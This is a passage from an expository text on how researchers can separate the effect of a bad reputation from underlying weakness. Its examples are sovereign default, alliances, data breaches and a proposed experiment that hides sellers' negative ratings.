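Unreliable states still find allies. Narang and LeVeck, in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, cite several studies showing this, including those of Gibler and of Crescenzi and colleagues. A bad reputation can still leave such states with fewer partners. It might also lead partners to demand different terms, in which case a count of alliances would understate the harm, just as the date of the first new loan understates the cost of default.

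### Separating memory from weakness

A before-and-after comparison can show an apparent penalty for a violation even when nobody remembers it. Suppose a recession halves every country's borrowing and countries default only in recessions. Defaulters' borrowing would then halve even if lenders forgot each default at once. The right comparison is with equally troubled countries that kept paying, but these are hard to find because severe trouble often causes default.

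A violation can also reveal an existing weakness. If a default shows lenders that a government's finances are worse than they thought, they will lend less, but part of that fall corrects their earlier overconfidence. Controls for public information, such as growth or debt, cannot separate this correction from punishment.

Cases in which the accused party was no worse than others come closest to isolating the effect of a bad reputation. The Swedish data are useful because the seller had performed as well as its rivals, and the Audi case because the allegations were mostly wrong. Neither shows how customers treat a party that did cheat, or separates distrust from inertia. Researchers could compare former customers with people choosing a provider for the first time. If only the former customers stayed away, personal experience would be the likely cause, but if both groups did, the firm's public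 reputation would be a better explanation.

Another approach is to study events whose timing outsiders largely control. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026), in *Hacking corporate reputations*, study which of a firm's stakeholders react to reputational damage and how firms try to repair it. They regard data breaches as a clear test case. Hackers can strike a firm whose business is otherwise healthy, so the damage need not follow a decline in sales or quality. But careless firms are easier to hack, and customers who leave may be reacting to that carelessness.

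Of these designs for studying default, the comparison within each lender's portfolio guards best against problems on the lender's side. Researchers could also rule out the country's current weakness as an explanation by adding a comparison between lenders that lost money in the default and lenders that did not, with both groups considering the same country in the same year. If the two groups were otherwise alike, any remaining difference would point to the injured lenders' own experience. This added comparison would miss the effect of the country's public reputation, however, because both groups can see the default.

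To isolate the effect of a public record, researchers need to change what partners can see about a party without changing the party itself. The experiment with invented star ratings did this for strangers in a single game. A trading site could do it over a longer period by hiding old negative ratings for randomly chosen sellers and comparing their sales with those of sellers whose old negative ratings stayed visible. The site would have to keep the change from sellers at first, because those who knew a rating had disappeared might also behave differently.
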